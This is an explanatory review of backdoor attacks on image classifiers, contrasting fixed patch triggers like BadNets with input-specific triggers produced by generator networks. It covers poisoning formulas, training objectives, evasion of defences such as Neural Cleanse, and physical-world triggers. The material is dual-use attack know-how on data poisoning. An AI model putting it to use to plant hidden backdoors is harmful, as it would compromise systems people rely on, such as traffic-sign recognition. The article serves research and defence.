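# Input-specific backdoor triggers made by generative models, and how they differ from fixed patch triggers

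## What is a backdoor in an image model, and how do poisoned images plant it?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training. The model handles ordinary inputs correctly but gives an output the attacker chose whenever an input contains a particular change, called the trigger. An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, and the attacker usually wants it to assign every picture with the trigger to a single class, called the target label. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes similar attacks on models that locate objects, outline regions or process video, but classification is the simplest case and where the field began.

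The earliest triggers were fixed patches, which put the same small pattern, such as a white square in a corner, on every poisoned image. From 2020 on, researchers trained neural networks called trigger generators to compute a different, usually invisible trigger for each image. The model learns both kinds of trigger the same way, from training examples that pair the trigger with the target label. This process is easiest to follow with a patch.

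### BadNets

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a user who pays an outside party to train a network. The user sends a network design and a training set, gets back a trained model, and accepts it if it scores well on images held out for checking. A dishonest trainer stamps a patch on copies of randomly chosen training images, gives the copies a label of their choice, and adds them to the training set. Training then runs as usual. Anyone who knows the patch can then stamp it on a new image and get the label the trainer chose.

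Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, write the stamping step as a formula:

x′ = x(1 − m) + p·m

Here x is the original image, x′ the poisoned one, p the pattern, and m a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The multiplication is done pixel by pixel. For a 3 × 3 white square in the lower right corner, the mask is 1 on those nine pixels and 0 everywhere else. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so a pixel inside the square with an original brightness of 0.3 becomes 0.3 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. A pixel outside it with the same brightness becomes 0.3 × 1 + p × 0 = 0.3, so it is unchanged whatever the value of p. The difference x′ − x, called the residual, is 0.7 at the first pixel and 0 at the second. Values of m between 0 and 1 blend the pattern with the image. With m = 0.1, the pixel inside the square goes from 0.3 only to 0.37, which is much harder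 to see.

Ordinary training teaches the network to detect the patch because it adjusts the weights to lower the total error over all images in the set, including the poisoned copies. A network that ignores the patch gets every poisoned copy wrong. Learning to detect the patch corrects these errors without adding any on the clean images, which do not contain it. Gu and his co-authors pictured the result as two networks side by side, one for the normal task and one for spotting the trigger, with a final layer that merges them. The attacker cannot add a second network, since the user fixes the design, so the experiments tested whether a single network of the ordinary shape could do both jobs.

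On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the clean images. The experiments covered all 90 ways of making a network mistake one digit for another. Error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for an honestly trained network, and error on triggered digits, measured against the attacker's labels, never exceeded 0.09%. On a US traffic-sign dataset, the triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The three backdoored models labelled between 90.3% and 94.2% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. A backdoored model also labelled a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence.

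With the bomb trigger, average accuracy on untouched signs fell from 90.0% to 87.1%. Accuracy on speed-limit signs alone fell further, from 88.3% to 76.3%, and a user who checked each class separately might have noticed that drop.

A fixed patch gives the network one recurring pattern to detect, and Gu and his co-authors found parts of their networks that responded to it. In the digit models, these were filters in the first layer. The traffic-sign models had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present.

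A more recent paper, *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026), analyses how strong a trigger must be when few samples are poisoned. It gives an exact solution for a small model in which a single artificial neuron separates two bell-shaped clouds of data, and a trigger of strength α is added to a fraction π of one class. If the neuron can only draw a straight boundary, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate scales as π^(−1/2), so with 100 times fewer poisoned samples the trigger must be ten times as strong. If the neuron can also adapt an internal feature to the data, as modern networks do, the required strength scales as π^(−1/4), and the trigger need only be about 3.2 times as strong. In both cases the change in clean accuracy is of order π², which is tiny when π is small. In experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) and CIFAR-10 (small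 photographs), feature-learning networks also needed a weaker trigger at every poison fraction. The derivation assumes that all poisoned samples share one fixed trigger direction, so it does not establish how strong a trigger that changes with each image must be.

### Measuring an attack

Papers calculate the poison rate, which measures how much of the training data is poisoned, in different ways, so their published figures are not always directly comparable. Suppose a training set holds 50,000 images in ten equal classes and an attacker alters 500 of them. Abbasi and colleagues divide the number of poisoned images by the size of the training set, which gives 500 / 50,000, or 1%. If the attacker instead adds 500 stamped copies and leaves the originals in place, the set grows to 50,500. *NT-ML* (2025), a paper on defences, divides by clean and poisoned images together, which gives 0.99%. The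 difference is small here, but with 25,000 added copies, dividing by the original 50,000 images gives 50%, while dividing by all 75,000 gives 33%. Seddik and Seddik count only the class from which the poisoned samples come, so 500 images from a class of 5,000 would be 10%.

Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test images that the victim model, the one trained on the poisoned data, labels correctly. Suppose that out of 10,000 such images, a model trained on clean data labels 9,400 correctly and the victim model labels 9,380 correctly. The victim model's clean accuracy is 93.8%, a drop of 0.2 percentage points, which is small enough that a user would attribute it to chance.

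The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the victim model assigns to the target label. For example, if an evaluator stamps the patch on the 9,000 test images outside the target class and the model labels 8,910 of them as the target, the rate is 99%. If the evaluator also included the 1,000 images from the target class, a model with no backdoor would score close to 10% just by labelling them correctly.

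Attack success means little without clean accuracy, since a broken model that puts every picture in the target class has a perfect success rate. The poison rate should be reported with both, because a higher rate generally makes the backdoor stronger and the tampering easier to notice. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained 11,120 backdoored models with varying triggers and poison rates, and found that the size of a patch influenced the outcome more than the poison rate did.

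### What the attacker controls

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the official taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by the attacker's capabilities. A backdoor attacker who uses poisoned data needs access to the training data to plant the backdoor and to the test input to trigger it. Other assumptions about the attacker vary widely, and there are three cases to distinguish.

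The strongest attacker trains the model and then hands it over, as in BadNets and in Nguyen and Tran's work. This attacker has total control of training and can choose the data, rewrite the training objective, or edit the weights by hand. In some of the BadNets digit experiments, Gu and his co-authors had to change training settings to get the error to settle. In a later experiment, which tested whether the traffic-sign backdoor survived retraining on Swedish signs, they multiplied the incoming weights of the trigger-detecting neurons by factors of up to 100. Someone who only contributes images could have done neither, although later authors often cite BadNets as the standard example of data poisoning.

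A weaker attacker can only supply images, for example by posting them where a dataset builder will collect them. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) assumes this kind of attacker, who can alter some training data but neither knows nor changes the training objective, the schedule or the design of the network. The attacker has to finish the poisoned images before the victim starts training. To test them beforehand, the attacker can train a surrogate model as a stand-in for the victim's, though images that work on the surrogate may not work on the victim's model.

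Some attackers, such as dishonest annotators, can change only the labels of training images. Vassilev and colleagues call this label flipping. These attackers cannot add anything to the images, so any trigger has to be something that some of the images already contain.

A trainer can change the data in any way a supplier or an annotator can, so any attack that works through data alone is also open to the trainer. An attack that relies on control of training, however, may not work for a supplier or an annotator. Nguyen and Tran, for example, train their trigger generator and the victim model together, with extra terms in the objective, so that each adapts to the other. If a supplier only added images from such a generator to someone else's dataset, a model trained on it in the ordinary way might not learn the trigger. Li and colleagues criticize a rival attack for requiring control of the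 training objective, which they think makes it much less of a threat in practice. Their point is sound, although they were promoting an attack of their own.

A company that trains on collected images can defend itself by searching the dataset for suspicious examples, but a customer who receives a finished model has no dataset to search. Survey categories can obscure this distinction. Abbasi and colleagues list Nguyen and Tran's attack under dataset poisoning, although its attacker runs the entire training process.

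### Dirty labels and clean labels

In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker controls the labels as well as the images and relabels the altered images as the target class, as in BadNets. In clean-label poisoning, every altered image keeps its correct label, either because someone else does the labelling or because the attacker expects a person to look through the data. Anyone who opens the file can see that a stamped picture of a dog labelled "aeroplane" is a mistake, whereas a stamped picture of an aeroplane with the same label looks at worst like a slightly damaged photograph.

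That same plausibility makes the clean-label attack harder to carry out. In the dog picture labelled "aeroplane", only the patch predicts the label, so the only general way for the network to lower its error on such pictures is to use the patch. In the aeroplane picture, the network can already predict the label from the wings and fuselage, so training on it gives the network little reliance on the patch. But the attack succeeds only if, at test time, the patch outweighs everything in a dog picture that indicates a dog.

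Turner, Tsipras and Madry concluded in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) that the poisoned images must be hard to classify without the trigger. They altered pictures of the target class to make them harder for a network to recognise, but kept the changes small enough that a person would still agree with the label, and then added the trigger. One method used adversarial perturbations, which are small pixel changes computed to mislead a network, and the other used a generative model. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, describes a different method by Saha and colleagues, who slightly adjusted natural images of the target class until a network's internal representation of them came close to its representation of images with the trigger.

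These methods help, but clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples to be effective, according to Vassilev and colleagues, and *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that their success rates are lower even then. A clean-label attacker who alters existing images can also use only those of the target class, or at most 5,000 of the 50,000 in the ten-class example. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the vast majority tested only against dirty-label attacks.

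### Autoencoders, conditional GANs and contrastive learning

Trigger generators use designs from other areas of machine learning, such as the autoencoder. In an autoencoder, an encoder network E turns an image x into a much shorter list of numbers, and a decoder network D rebuilds the image from that list. Training reduces the difference between x and the reconstruction D(E(x)), which forces the list to keep what matters most about the image. The same encoder-decoder structure can also produce outputs other than a copy. Nguyen and Tran's generator, for example, takes an image and outputs a trigger pattern for it.

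A generative adversarial network, or GAN, also consists of two networks, but they compete. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives both real and generated images and has to tell them apart. Each network improves against the other, and if training goes well, the generated images end up with the same statistics as the real ones. In a conditional GAN, both networks also receive side information, such as a class. If the class is "cat", the generator has to produce a convincing picture of a cat, because the discriminator can reject a realistic picture of anything else. Whoever runs the generator can then use the side information to influence what it produces.

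Contrastive learning trains a network's representations, the lists of numbers into which it turns its inputs. It pulls the representations of matching items together, for instance two crops of one photograph, and pushes those of other items apart. A common contrastive loss takes the similarity s between an item and its match, computes exp(s/τ), divides by the sum of the same quantity over the match and all the other items, and takes the negative logarithm. The constant τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. With τ = 0.5, a similarity of 0.9 to the match and 0.1 to each of two other items, the loss is about 0.34. If the similarity to the match also falls to 0.1, so that the match is no longer distinguishable from the others, the loss rises to about 1.10. An attacker can choose what counts as a match, for example by treating images that carry the same hidden message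 as matching even when the pictures themselves have nothing in common.

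## How does a trigger made for one image differ from a fixed patch?

A fixed patch attack stamps every image x with the same pattern p through the same mask m, producing x′ = x(1 − m) + p·m. An input-specific attack computes the pattern, or the whole poisoned image, from x. Two papers from 2020 gave formal conditions that distinguish input-specific triggers from fixed ones, one much stronger than the other.

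### Two definitions

Li and colleagues write G for the generator that produces poisoned images and T(G(x)) for the trigger contained in the poisoned version of image x. They call an attack sample-specific if

T(G(xᵢ)) ≠ T(G(xⱼ)) for every pair of different images xᵢ and xⱼ.

A trigger is sample-specific only if T, the pattern the attacker adds, changes from image to image. A white square fails this condition because T is the same square every time. Its residual, the difference between the poisoned image and the original, still depends on the picture under it, because the square brightens dark pixels more than light ones. An older attack blends one faint pattern into every image. Its residuals also vary, but Li and colleagues do not count it as sample-specific because the pattern stays the same. Their own generator adds noise to the image, so its trigger and residual are the same.

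Nguyen and Tran call an attack input-aware if its trigger is a function of the clean image, t = g(x). Taken literally, this rules out almost nothing, since a generator that returns the same square for every image is also a function. The real content lies in what they call a strict input-aware attack, which must meet two further conditions. One is diversity, meaning that there is some number ε > 0 such that

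‖g(xⱼ) − g(xᵢ)‖ / ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖ > ε for all i ≠ j.

The double bars measure the overall size of a difference. With ε = 0.1, two images at a distance of 100 must have triggers more than 10 apart, while two nearly identical images may have nearly identical triggers. The other condition is non-reusability:

f(B(xᵢ, g(xⱼ))) = yᵢ for all i ≠ j.

Here B is the stamping operation, f the classifier and yᵢ the correct label of image i. If someone puts the trigger of image j on image i, the classifier must still label image i correctly. (The formula printed in the paper has image i's own trigger in this place, which would mean that the attack never worked. The accompanying text refers to the other image's trigger.)

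An attacker can measure how much the triggers for different images differ before any victim model exists. Whether a trigger made for one image fails on another also depends on what the classifier has learned, so an attacker who only supplies images cannot guarantee that it will fail.

### Different triggers with a shared component

The condition that Li and colleagues set is weak, as a small example shows. Take two images of four pixels each, with brightness from 0 to 255, and suppose a generator produces these residuals:

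r₁ = (+4, −4, +4, −4)

r₂ = (−4, +4, +4, −4)

They differ, so the pair passes. But their average is (0, 0, +4, −4), and each residual is this average plus a part of its own:

r₁ = (0, 0, +4, −4) + (+4, −4, 0, 0)

r₂ = (0, 0, +4, −4) + (−4, +4, 0, 0)

In both images, the third pixel gains 8 levels of brightness relative to the fourth. A model can learn to respond to that change alone and ignore the first two pixels, where the changes have opposite signs. The model has then learned a fixed trigger, even though no two poisoned images carry the same residual. A defender who searches for one change that makes the model give every image the target label can also find this shared component.

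The diversity condition does not exclude this case. The residuals differ by (8, −8, 0, 0), which has a size of √128, or about 11.3. If the two images differ by 50 levels at every pixel, they are 100 apart, and the ratio of 0.113 satisfies the condition with ε = 0.1. Because there are only finitely many digital images of a given size, some positive ε always satisfies the condition once all triggers differ, so it restricts the triggers meaningfully only if ε is large enough. The case is excluded by non-reusability, because adding r₁ to the second image changes its third and fourth pixels exactly as r₂ would, and the model then gives the target label where the definition requires the correct one.

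Nguyen and Tran trained a CIFAR-10 model with a term in the objective that rewards diverse triggers but without the term that penalises reusing a trigger on other images. On clean images and on images with their own triggers, the model did as well as one trained with both terms. When images carried another image's trigger, it labelled only about 10% correctly, as expected with ten classes if nearly every image gets the target label. Neural Cleanse, a trigger inversion defence that looks for an unusually small change that works on all images, gave this model an anomaly score of 9.43, well above its alarm threshold of 2.

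With the penalty on reuse, the models correctly labelled 95.3% of images carrying a trigger made for another image on MNIST, 88.2% on CIFAR-10 and 96.8% on a German traffic-sign dataset. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 6.5 percentage points lower with such a trigger than with no trigger. The strict definition requires correct labelling for every pair of images, so the attack meets it only approximately.

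Li and colleagues ran a similar test but counted the images classified as the target label. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, attack success fell from 99.5% with an image's own trigger to 23.3% with a borrowed one. On a dataset of celebrity faces, it fell only from 100% to 98.1%. They suggest that the learned trigger carries over more easily between faces because faces resemble one another. The face triggers satisfied their definition, yet could be copied from one picture to another with almost no drop in attack success.

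### Triggers that vary without depending on the image

An attacker can also vary the trigger without looking at the image. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Wen and colleagues, 2020) introduced three ways to do this. The Random Backdoor fills a small patch with random pixel values and places it at one of several permitted positions. The Backdoor Generating Network is a neural network that computes the patch from a list of random numbers rather than from the image. A conditional version also receives the target label, so the attacker can make different patches for different labels. All three methods had an attack success rate of about 100%. On CIFAR-10, models with a backdoor for every class had a clean accuracy of 92.0% to 92.1%, against 92.4% for a clean model.

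When patches are drawn from a set without repeats, any two poisoned images carry different triggers, which is all that the inequality of Li and colleagues requires. But a patch drawn for one image works just as well on another, because every patch in the set activates the backdoor on every image. Using a generator does not change this, nor does it guarantee variety. On MNIST, the generating network at first produced very similar patches because its objective did not reward differences. Salem and colleagues had to add randomness inside the network to get visibly different ones.

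WaNet, which Abad and colleagues included in their 2023 study, is a different kind of borderline case. It slightly bends every image with the same randomly generated warping field, a map of small shifts. The residual still differs between images because it depends on the edges and textures that the warp displaces. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) classify WaNet as sample-specific in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers*. That classification is correct only if the trigger is defined as the residual rather than the warping field.

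Authors use the word "dynamic" for several of these designs, so the word alone does not identify which one is meant. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022), a paper on detecting backdoors, applies it to triggers that vary from sample to sample and adds that they should be unique and non-reusable. The random patches of Salem and colleagues also vary, but they are fully reusable.

### Where the change sits and how visible it is

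A fixed patch usually covers a small area, while many trigger generators alter the whole image. Li and colleagues compared a patch of 20 × 20 pixels, or 0.8% of a 224 × 224 image, with their own trigger, which was noise covering the whole image. On ImageNet images, the largest change to any pixel value was about 236 levels out of 255 for the patch and 83 for the noise.

Averaged over the whole image, the two changes were much closer in size. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of average squared pixel difference that is higher for closer matches to the original, was 25.6 decibels for the patch and 27.2 for the noise. The typical change per pixel was therefore roughly 13 brightness levels for the patch and 11 for the noise. Since the noise changes the image only somewhat less than the patch does, it is harder to notice mainly because it is spread thinly.

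Input-specific triggers are not always harder to see than fixed ones. Nguyen and Tran concede that their input-specific patterns look unnatural, and Wang and colleagues classify the attack as visible. Li and colleagues made a fixed trigger fainter by blending the same square into every image at low opacity. This raised the signal-to-noise ratio to 45.8 decibels, far higher than with the noise from their own attack, but they still found the square obvious on dark backgrounds.

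### How fixed triggers depend on size, position and appearance

The 2023 study by Abad and colleagues found that patch size mattered more than the poison rate. They tested black, white and green squares in the four corners and the middle of the image, with sides of 4%, 6% and 8% of the image's width and height. Small changes in size sometimes decided whether the attack worked. With AlexNet, an early image classifier, on MNIST digits, attack success was about 10% for the two smaller sizes and reached 80% in some settings for the largest. With a ResNet, a deeper and more modern design, on CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 1%, enlarging the side of a black square in the bottom right corner from 6% to 8% raised attack success from 40% to more than 90%.

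The best position depended on the dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the digit or object is usually in the centre, the smaller squares worked less well in the middle than in the corners. On TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, the squares worked in the middle and mostly failed in the corners. The best colour depended on the background. A black square in the corner of an MNIST image, which is already black, had little effect, while a white one worked.

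Abad and colleagues also tested the noise triggers of Li and colleagues and WaNet, both of which cover the whole image. At a poison rate of 2%, attack success reached at most 90% for the noise and 59% for WaNet, compared with 99% for a patch. At 0.5%, the maximum fell to 50% for the noise and 12% for WaNet. Abad and colleagues concluded that such triggers may be impractical for an attacker who can alter few images. However, they started from networks already trained on other images and retrained only the last layers, and they found that backdoors are easier to plant when the whole network is trained from scratch. Li and colleagues had reported over 95% attack success at the same 2% poison rate.

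An attacker chooses a fixed patch's size, position and colour before training, and the patch can fail if it changes between training and use. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 models to respond to a 3 × 3 square in the bottom right corner, then moved the square in the test images. Their team overlaps with the one behind the sample-specific noise attack. A shift of two or three pixels, less than a tenth of the image's width, cut attack success from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the square's grey pixels also reduced success sharply, but brightening them did not.

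A user who knows nothing about the trigger can exploit this sensitivity by transforming every image before classifying it. In the same paper, flipping test images left to right reduced attack success to about 1% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Shrinking the images by four pixels and padding the edges at random reduced attack success to below 2%, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 to 4.3 points. Flipping had no effect on one attack because its trigger was symmetrical.

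Changes that left the patch in place had far less effect on the attack. Attack success stayed at 100% under random noise strong enough to cut clean accuracy to 36.4%, and under moderate shifts in hue, contrast, brightness and saturation. So for these small squares, position mattered more than exact colour.

The sensitivity came from the training examples rather than from the use of a patch. When Li, Zhai and colleagues randomly flipped and shrank the poisoned images during training, the patch worked about 100% of the time under the same transformations at test time. The attack succeeded less often when they shrank the test images more than any training image. The model had learned to respond to a varying patch, but only within roughly the range of variation in its training images.

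### Copying the trigger and using it on physical objects

Anyone who has seen a fixed patch can copy it, print it and use it on another image. This makes the attack easy to carry out but also easy to undo. Salem and colleagues point out that a defender who obtains a single poisoned input can cut out the trigger, add it to correctly labelled images and retrain the model to ignore it. If input-specific triggers cannot be reused, a trigger cut from one image won't work on any other. The attacker must then keep the generator secret, because a defender who obtained it could produce poisoned images at will.

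The attacker must keep the generator and run it on every image they want misclassified, which takes little time. The encoder of Li and colleagues needed 0.2 seconds per image, and the two small networks of Nguyen and Tran, one for the mask and one for the pattern, needed about 3 milliseconds together. The attacker also needs access to the digital image before it reaches the classifier, which is harder to arrange. An attacker can put a fixed patch on a road sign as a sticker, but cannot compute an input-specific trigger for a passing car's photograph before the car takes it.

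An attacker could print a poisoned picture and hold it up to the camera, but printing and photographing destroy fine detail. Wang and colleagues tested this with attacks that had all succeeded more than 93% of the time on the original files, using one dataset of dog breeds and one of food:

| Attack | Success after printing and photographing, dogs | Food |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (fixed patch) | 0% | 6.7% |
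| Li and colleagues (input-specific noise) | 0% | 6.7% |
| Nguyen and Tran (input-specific pattern) | 0% | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues (object drawn into each image) | 97.6% | 93.3% |

The percentages are all multiples of 1/42 for dogs and 1/30 for food, which suggests that the test sets were very small, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. The fixed patch failed along with the generated triggers. Li, Zhai and colleagues likewise found that an ordinary patch failed on photographed prints, while one trained with random flips and shrinking succeeded, though they showed only a handful of pictures. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), by largely the same authors, explains that the location and appearance of a photographed trigger may not match those in the training images. A patch has an advantage on physical objects only if the model has learned to tolerate such differences.

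Digital processing can damage a trigger less than printing and photographing it. In Nguyen and Tran's main experiment, attack success stayed at 99.6% after light smoothing, although clean accuracy fell from 94.7% to 69.3%. The attack success figure may overstate the trigger's robustness, because a damaged image might end up in the single target class for other reasons. In a version of the attack that sends each class to a different target, the same smoothing cut attack success from 93.2% to 66.6%, about as much as it cut clean accuracy.

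More recent work still treats physical use as a weakness of subtle triggers. Abbasi and colleagues report that making a trigger harder to see, including by generating it separately for each sample, often makes it more fragile under physical changes. *FIGhost* (2025), which uses fluorescent ink on traffic signs, also describes pixel-level triggers as hard to deploy in the physical world.

For physical attacks, researchers have used real objects as triggers. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested seven everyday objects. *Detector Collapse* (2024), an attack on systems that locate objects in a scene, attributes poor physical performance to reliance on a fixed pattern. The attack uses an image generator to add varied basketballs to the training pictures, and a real basketball then activates the backdoor. Wang and colleagues took the same approach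 with classifiers, using an image-editing model to fit objects such as red flowers and strawberries into each picture. On 100 photographs of each real object, their attack succeeded 59% to 68% of the time at a poison rate of 5%, and 81% to 100% of the time at 30%.

Each edited picture contains a different flower, so these triggers are sample-specific in the sense of Li and colleagues. A real red flower can also activate the backdoor in a scene the attacker has never processed, because the model has learned what the flowers have in common. Nguyen and Tran's strict definition rules out this kind of reuse.

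## How does a trigger generator work when the attacker also trains the model?

An attacker who trains the model can train the trigger generator alongside it. The generator then learns to make triggers that the model picks up easily, and the model learns to respond to them. Researchers first used generators for a simpler kind of poisoning without triggers, in which the generated training data lowered a model's accuracy on ordinary images.

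### Generators before triggers

In *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2017) considered an attacker who knows a network's design and weights and can add mislabelled images to the data used to keep retraining it. The attacker looks for the image that will most increase the network's error on normal images. A direct search changes each pixel slightly, one at a time, and measures the effect on the error. Yang and colleagues instead trained an autoencoder to produce the image, using the change in the network's error as feedback. In their most demanding CIFAR-10 test, this reduced the time per poisoned image from 57 minutes to 14 seconds, and both methods cut accuracy from 71% to about 21%. On MNIST, the generator did less damage than the direct search, leaving accuracy at 16.6% rather than 8.8%.

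Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, added faint noise to every training image and kept all the labels correct. Their generator produces noise for each image, with a limit on how much any pixel can change. A stand-in classifier trains on the noisy images, and the generator learns to maximise that classifier's error on clean images. Classifiers trained on the noisy CIFAR-10 data labelled 28.8% of clean test images correctly, compared with 77.3% after normal training. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 0.25%. Guessing would give about 10%, so the MNIST classifier must have learned systematically wrong associations.

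Feng and colleagues then gave the classifiers the noise without the pictures. The classifiers still predicted the correct label 73% to 95% of the time, depending on the dataset. A network can therefore learn to infer a class from noise that a generator computes separately for each image, as an input-specific backdoor requires. The test does not show whether the noise for images of one class had a common component.

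A third early method, from *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019), added a discriminator, so its generator has to produce data that both raises a classifier's error and resembles genuine data. Increasing the weight on the second aim makes the poisoned data harder to detect but less harmful. At zero, the generator is trained only to raise the classifier's error.

Salem and colleagues applied joint training to triggers in 2020 with their Backdoor Generating Network, which turns random numbers into patches. Each round of training produces two losses. The clean loss measures how far the classifier's outputs on ordinary images are from the correct labels, and the backdoor loss measures how far its outputs on images stamped with a patch are from the target label. The classifier's weights change to lower the sum of the two losses, while the generator's weights change to lower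 only the backdoor loss. Both updates therefore push the backdoor loss down, unlike in a GAN, where the two networks have opposing objectives.

This generator takes only random numbers as input, so it cannot fit the patch to the image the way Nguyen and Tran's generator did later in 2020.

### The Input-Aware Dynamic attack

Nguyen and Tran used an encoder-decoder network to turn each image into a colour pattern of the same size, and a second network of almost the same design to produce the mask. They trained the mask network first and then froze it, because this made training more stable. They then trained the pattern generator g and the classifier f together.

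For each image, the training procedure chooses one of three modes at random. Suppose the target label is "aeroplane", the image x shows a cat, and another randomly chosen image x′ shows a frog.

- In clean mode, the classifier receives the cat picture unaltered and should answer "cat".
- In attack mode, it receives the cat picture with the trigger made for that picture and should answer "aeroplane".
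- In cross-trigger mode, it receives the cat picture with the trigger made for the frog picture and should answer "cat".

BadNets training has only the first two modes. The third teaches the classifier to ignore a trigger that was made for a different image.

The classification loss in every mode is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the desired label. Suppose that probability is 0.9 in clean mode and 0.9 in attack mode, but only 0.1 in cross-trigger mode, because the frog's trigger also makes the classifier label the cat "aeroplane". The losses are then 0.11, 0.11 and 2.30. Nearly all the loss comes from cross-trigger mode, so the next adjustments mostly make the classifier respond less to the frog's trigger on a cat and change the generator so that the two triggers are easier to tell apart.

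The objective also contains a diversity loss:

L_div = ‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

The diversity loss is the distance between two images divided by the distance between their triggers, which is the inverse of the ratio in the diversity condition. It penalises a generator that gives different images nearly the same trigger. If the images are 100 apart, the loss is 2 when the triggers are 50 apart and 100 when they are 1 apart, and it grows without limit as the triggers become identical. The penalty is smaller when the images themselves are alike. The total objective is the classification loss plus the diversity loss times a constant that sets its importance.

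Without the diversity loss, the generator produced the same pattern for every image. Neither clean mode nor attack mode penalizes this. A single pattern is enough to lower the attack loss, and it is easier for the classifier to learn than thousands of different ones.

Cross-trigger mode should discourage the generator from always returning one pattern, since that makes the classifier's task impossible. The cat picture with its own trigger is then identical to the cat picture with the frog's trigger, but the classifier has to label the first "aeroplane" and the second "cat". In the CIFAR-10 experiment, however, training failed instead of producing varied triggers, and accuracy stayed at about 10% in all three tests. Nguyen and Tran attribute the failure to the contradictory requirements. That explains the poor results on images with triggers, but clean images involve no contradiction, so it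 is less clear why the classifier failed to learn those as well.

When Nguyen and Tran removed both the diversity loss and cross-trigger mode, training succeeded but produced an ordinary fixed-trigger backdoor. With the diversity loss alone, the triggers differed but worked on any image. The attack needs both parts because the diversity loss makes the triggers vary, while cross-trigger mode trains the classifier to respond only to a trigger generated for that image.

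### How well the triggers stay tied to their images

Nguyen and Tran tested the finished models on images that neither network had received during training, with these results:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success with the image's own trigger | Accuracy with another image's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.54% | 99.54% | 95.25% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 94.65% | 99.32% | 88.16% |
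| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 99.27% | 99.84% | 96.80% |

The attack column shows that the backdoor works on new images with new triggers, so the classifier has not just memorised the triggers from its training set. Clean accuracy was about the same as for models without a backdoor.

The last column shows that non-reusability is only approximate. The 6.5-point gap on CIFAR-10 is about 650 extra mistakes in 10,000 test images. Nguyen and Tran do not report which labels the classifier gave these images. A borrowed trigger may sometimes activate the backdoor, or its visible pattern may make the picture harder to recognise. Even if every wrong answer had been the target label, a borrowed trigger would have worked on fewer than 12% of the test images.

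*Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder* (2023), which proposes a competing attack, claims that Nguyen and Tran's triggers often work on images other than the ones they were made for. The CIFAR-10 figures support the milder criticism that a minority of triggers may do so.

One reason for the gap is that training can cover only a small sample of the possible combinations. With 50,000 training images, there are about 2.5 billion ways to put one image's trigger on another. Nguyen and Tran trained for roughly 600 passes through the data, so even if every image had carried a borrowed trigger on every pass, training would have covered little more than 1% of them. Using cross-trigger mode more often raised cross-trigger accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80% to 93% over the range they tried. Using attack mode more often also raised it, which they had not expected.

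The all-to-all version of the attack gives each class a different target, so a triggered image from class 3 is labelled 4, for example. Attack success was 98.5% on MNIST, 93.2% on CIFAR-10 and 98.1% on the traffic signs. These figures are slightly lower than for the all-to-one version, as expected, because the classifier must recognise the original class before it can move an image to the next one. Cross-trigger accuracy was 4.6 to 5.1 points below clean accuracy, so the gap does not depend on using a single target.

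### LIRA and the limit on visibility

Nguyen and Tran's objective contains nothing that keeps the trigger faint, and their patterns are easy to see. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, made invisibility a condition of the training problem. Their generator g produces noise that covers the whole image, and the poisoned image is

T(x) = x + g(x), where no pixel changes by more than ε.

The classifier has to minimise

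α · L(f(x), y) + β · L(f(T(x)), η(y)),

added up over all training images. L is the cross-entropy, y the correct label and η(y) the label that the attacker wants for the poisoned version. The constants α and β set the relative importance of clean images and poisoned ones. The generator has to minimise only the second loss, for the current classifier and within the limit ε.

The generator and classifier are both trained to make the backdoor work, so they only partly resemble the competing networks in a GAN, to which Doan and colleagues compare them. But each time the generator changes its noise, the classifier adapts to the new poisoned images and may become worse at classifying clean ones. If both networks change at every step, the backdoor loss can also drop to almost zero early on, after which the classifier improves only slowly on clean images.

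Their solution was to train in two stages. In the first, the classifier trains for a while on noise from a fixed generator, while a copy of the generator learns from the classifier's progress and then replaces the original. Feng and colleagues had used nearly the same procedure in 2019 to stabilise their accuracy-lowering attack. In the second stage, the generator no longer changes, and the classifier continues to train on clean and poisoned images until its clean accuracy recovers. The second stage mattered little on MNIST, which a classifier learns within a few passes through the data, but on the other datasets the first stage alone left clean accuracy too low.

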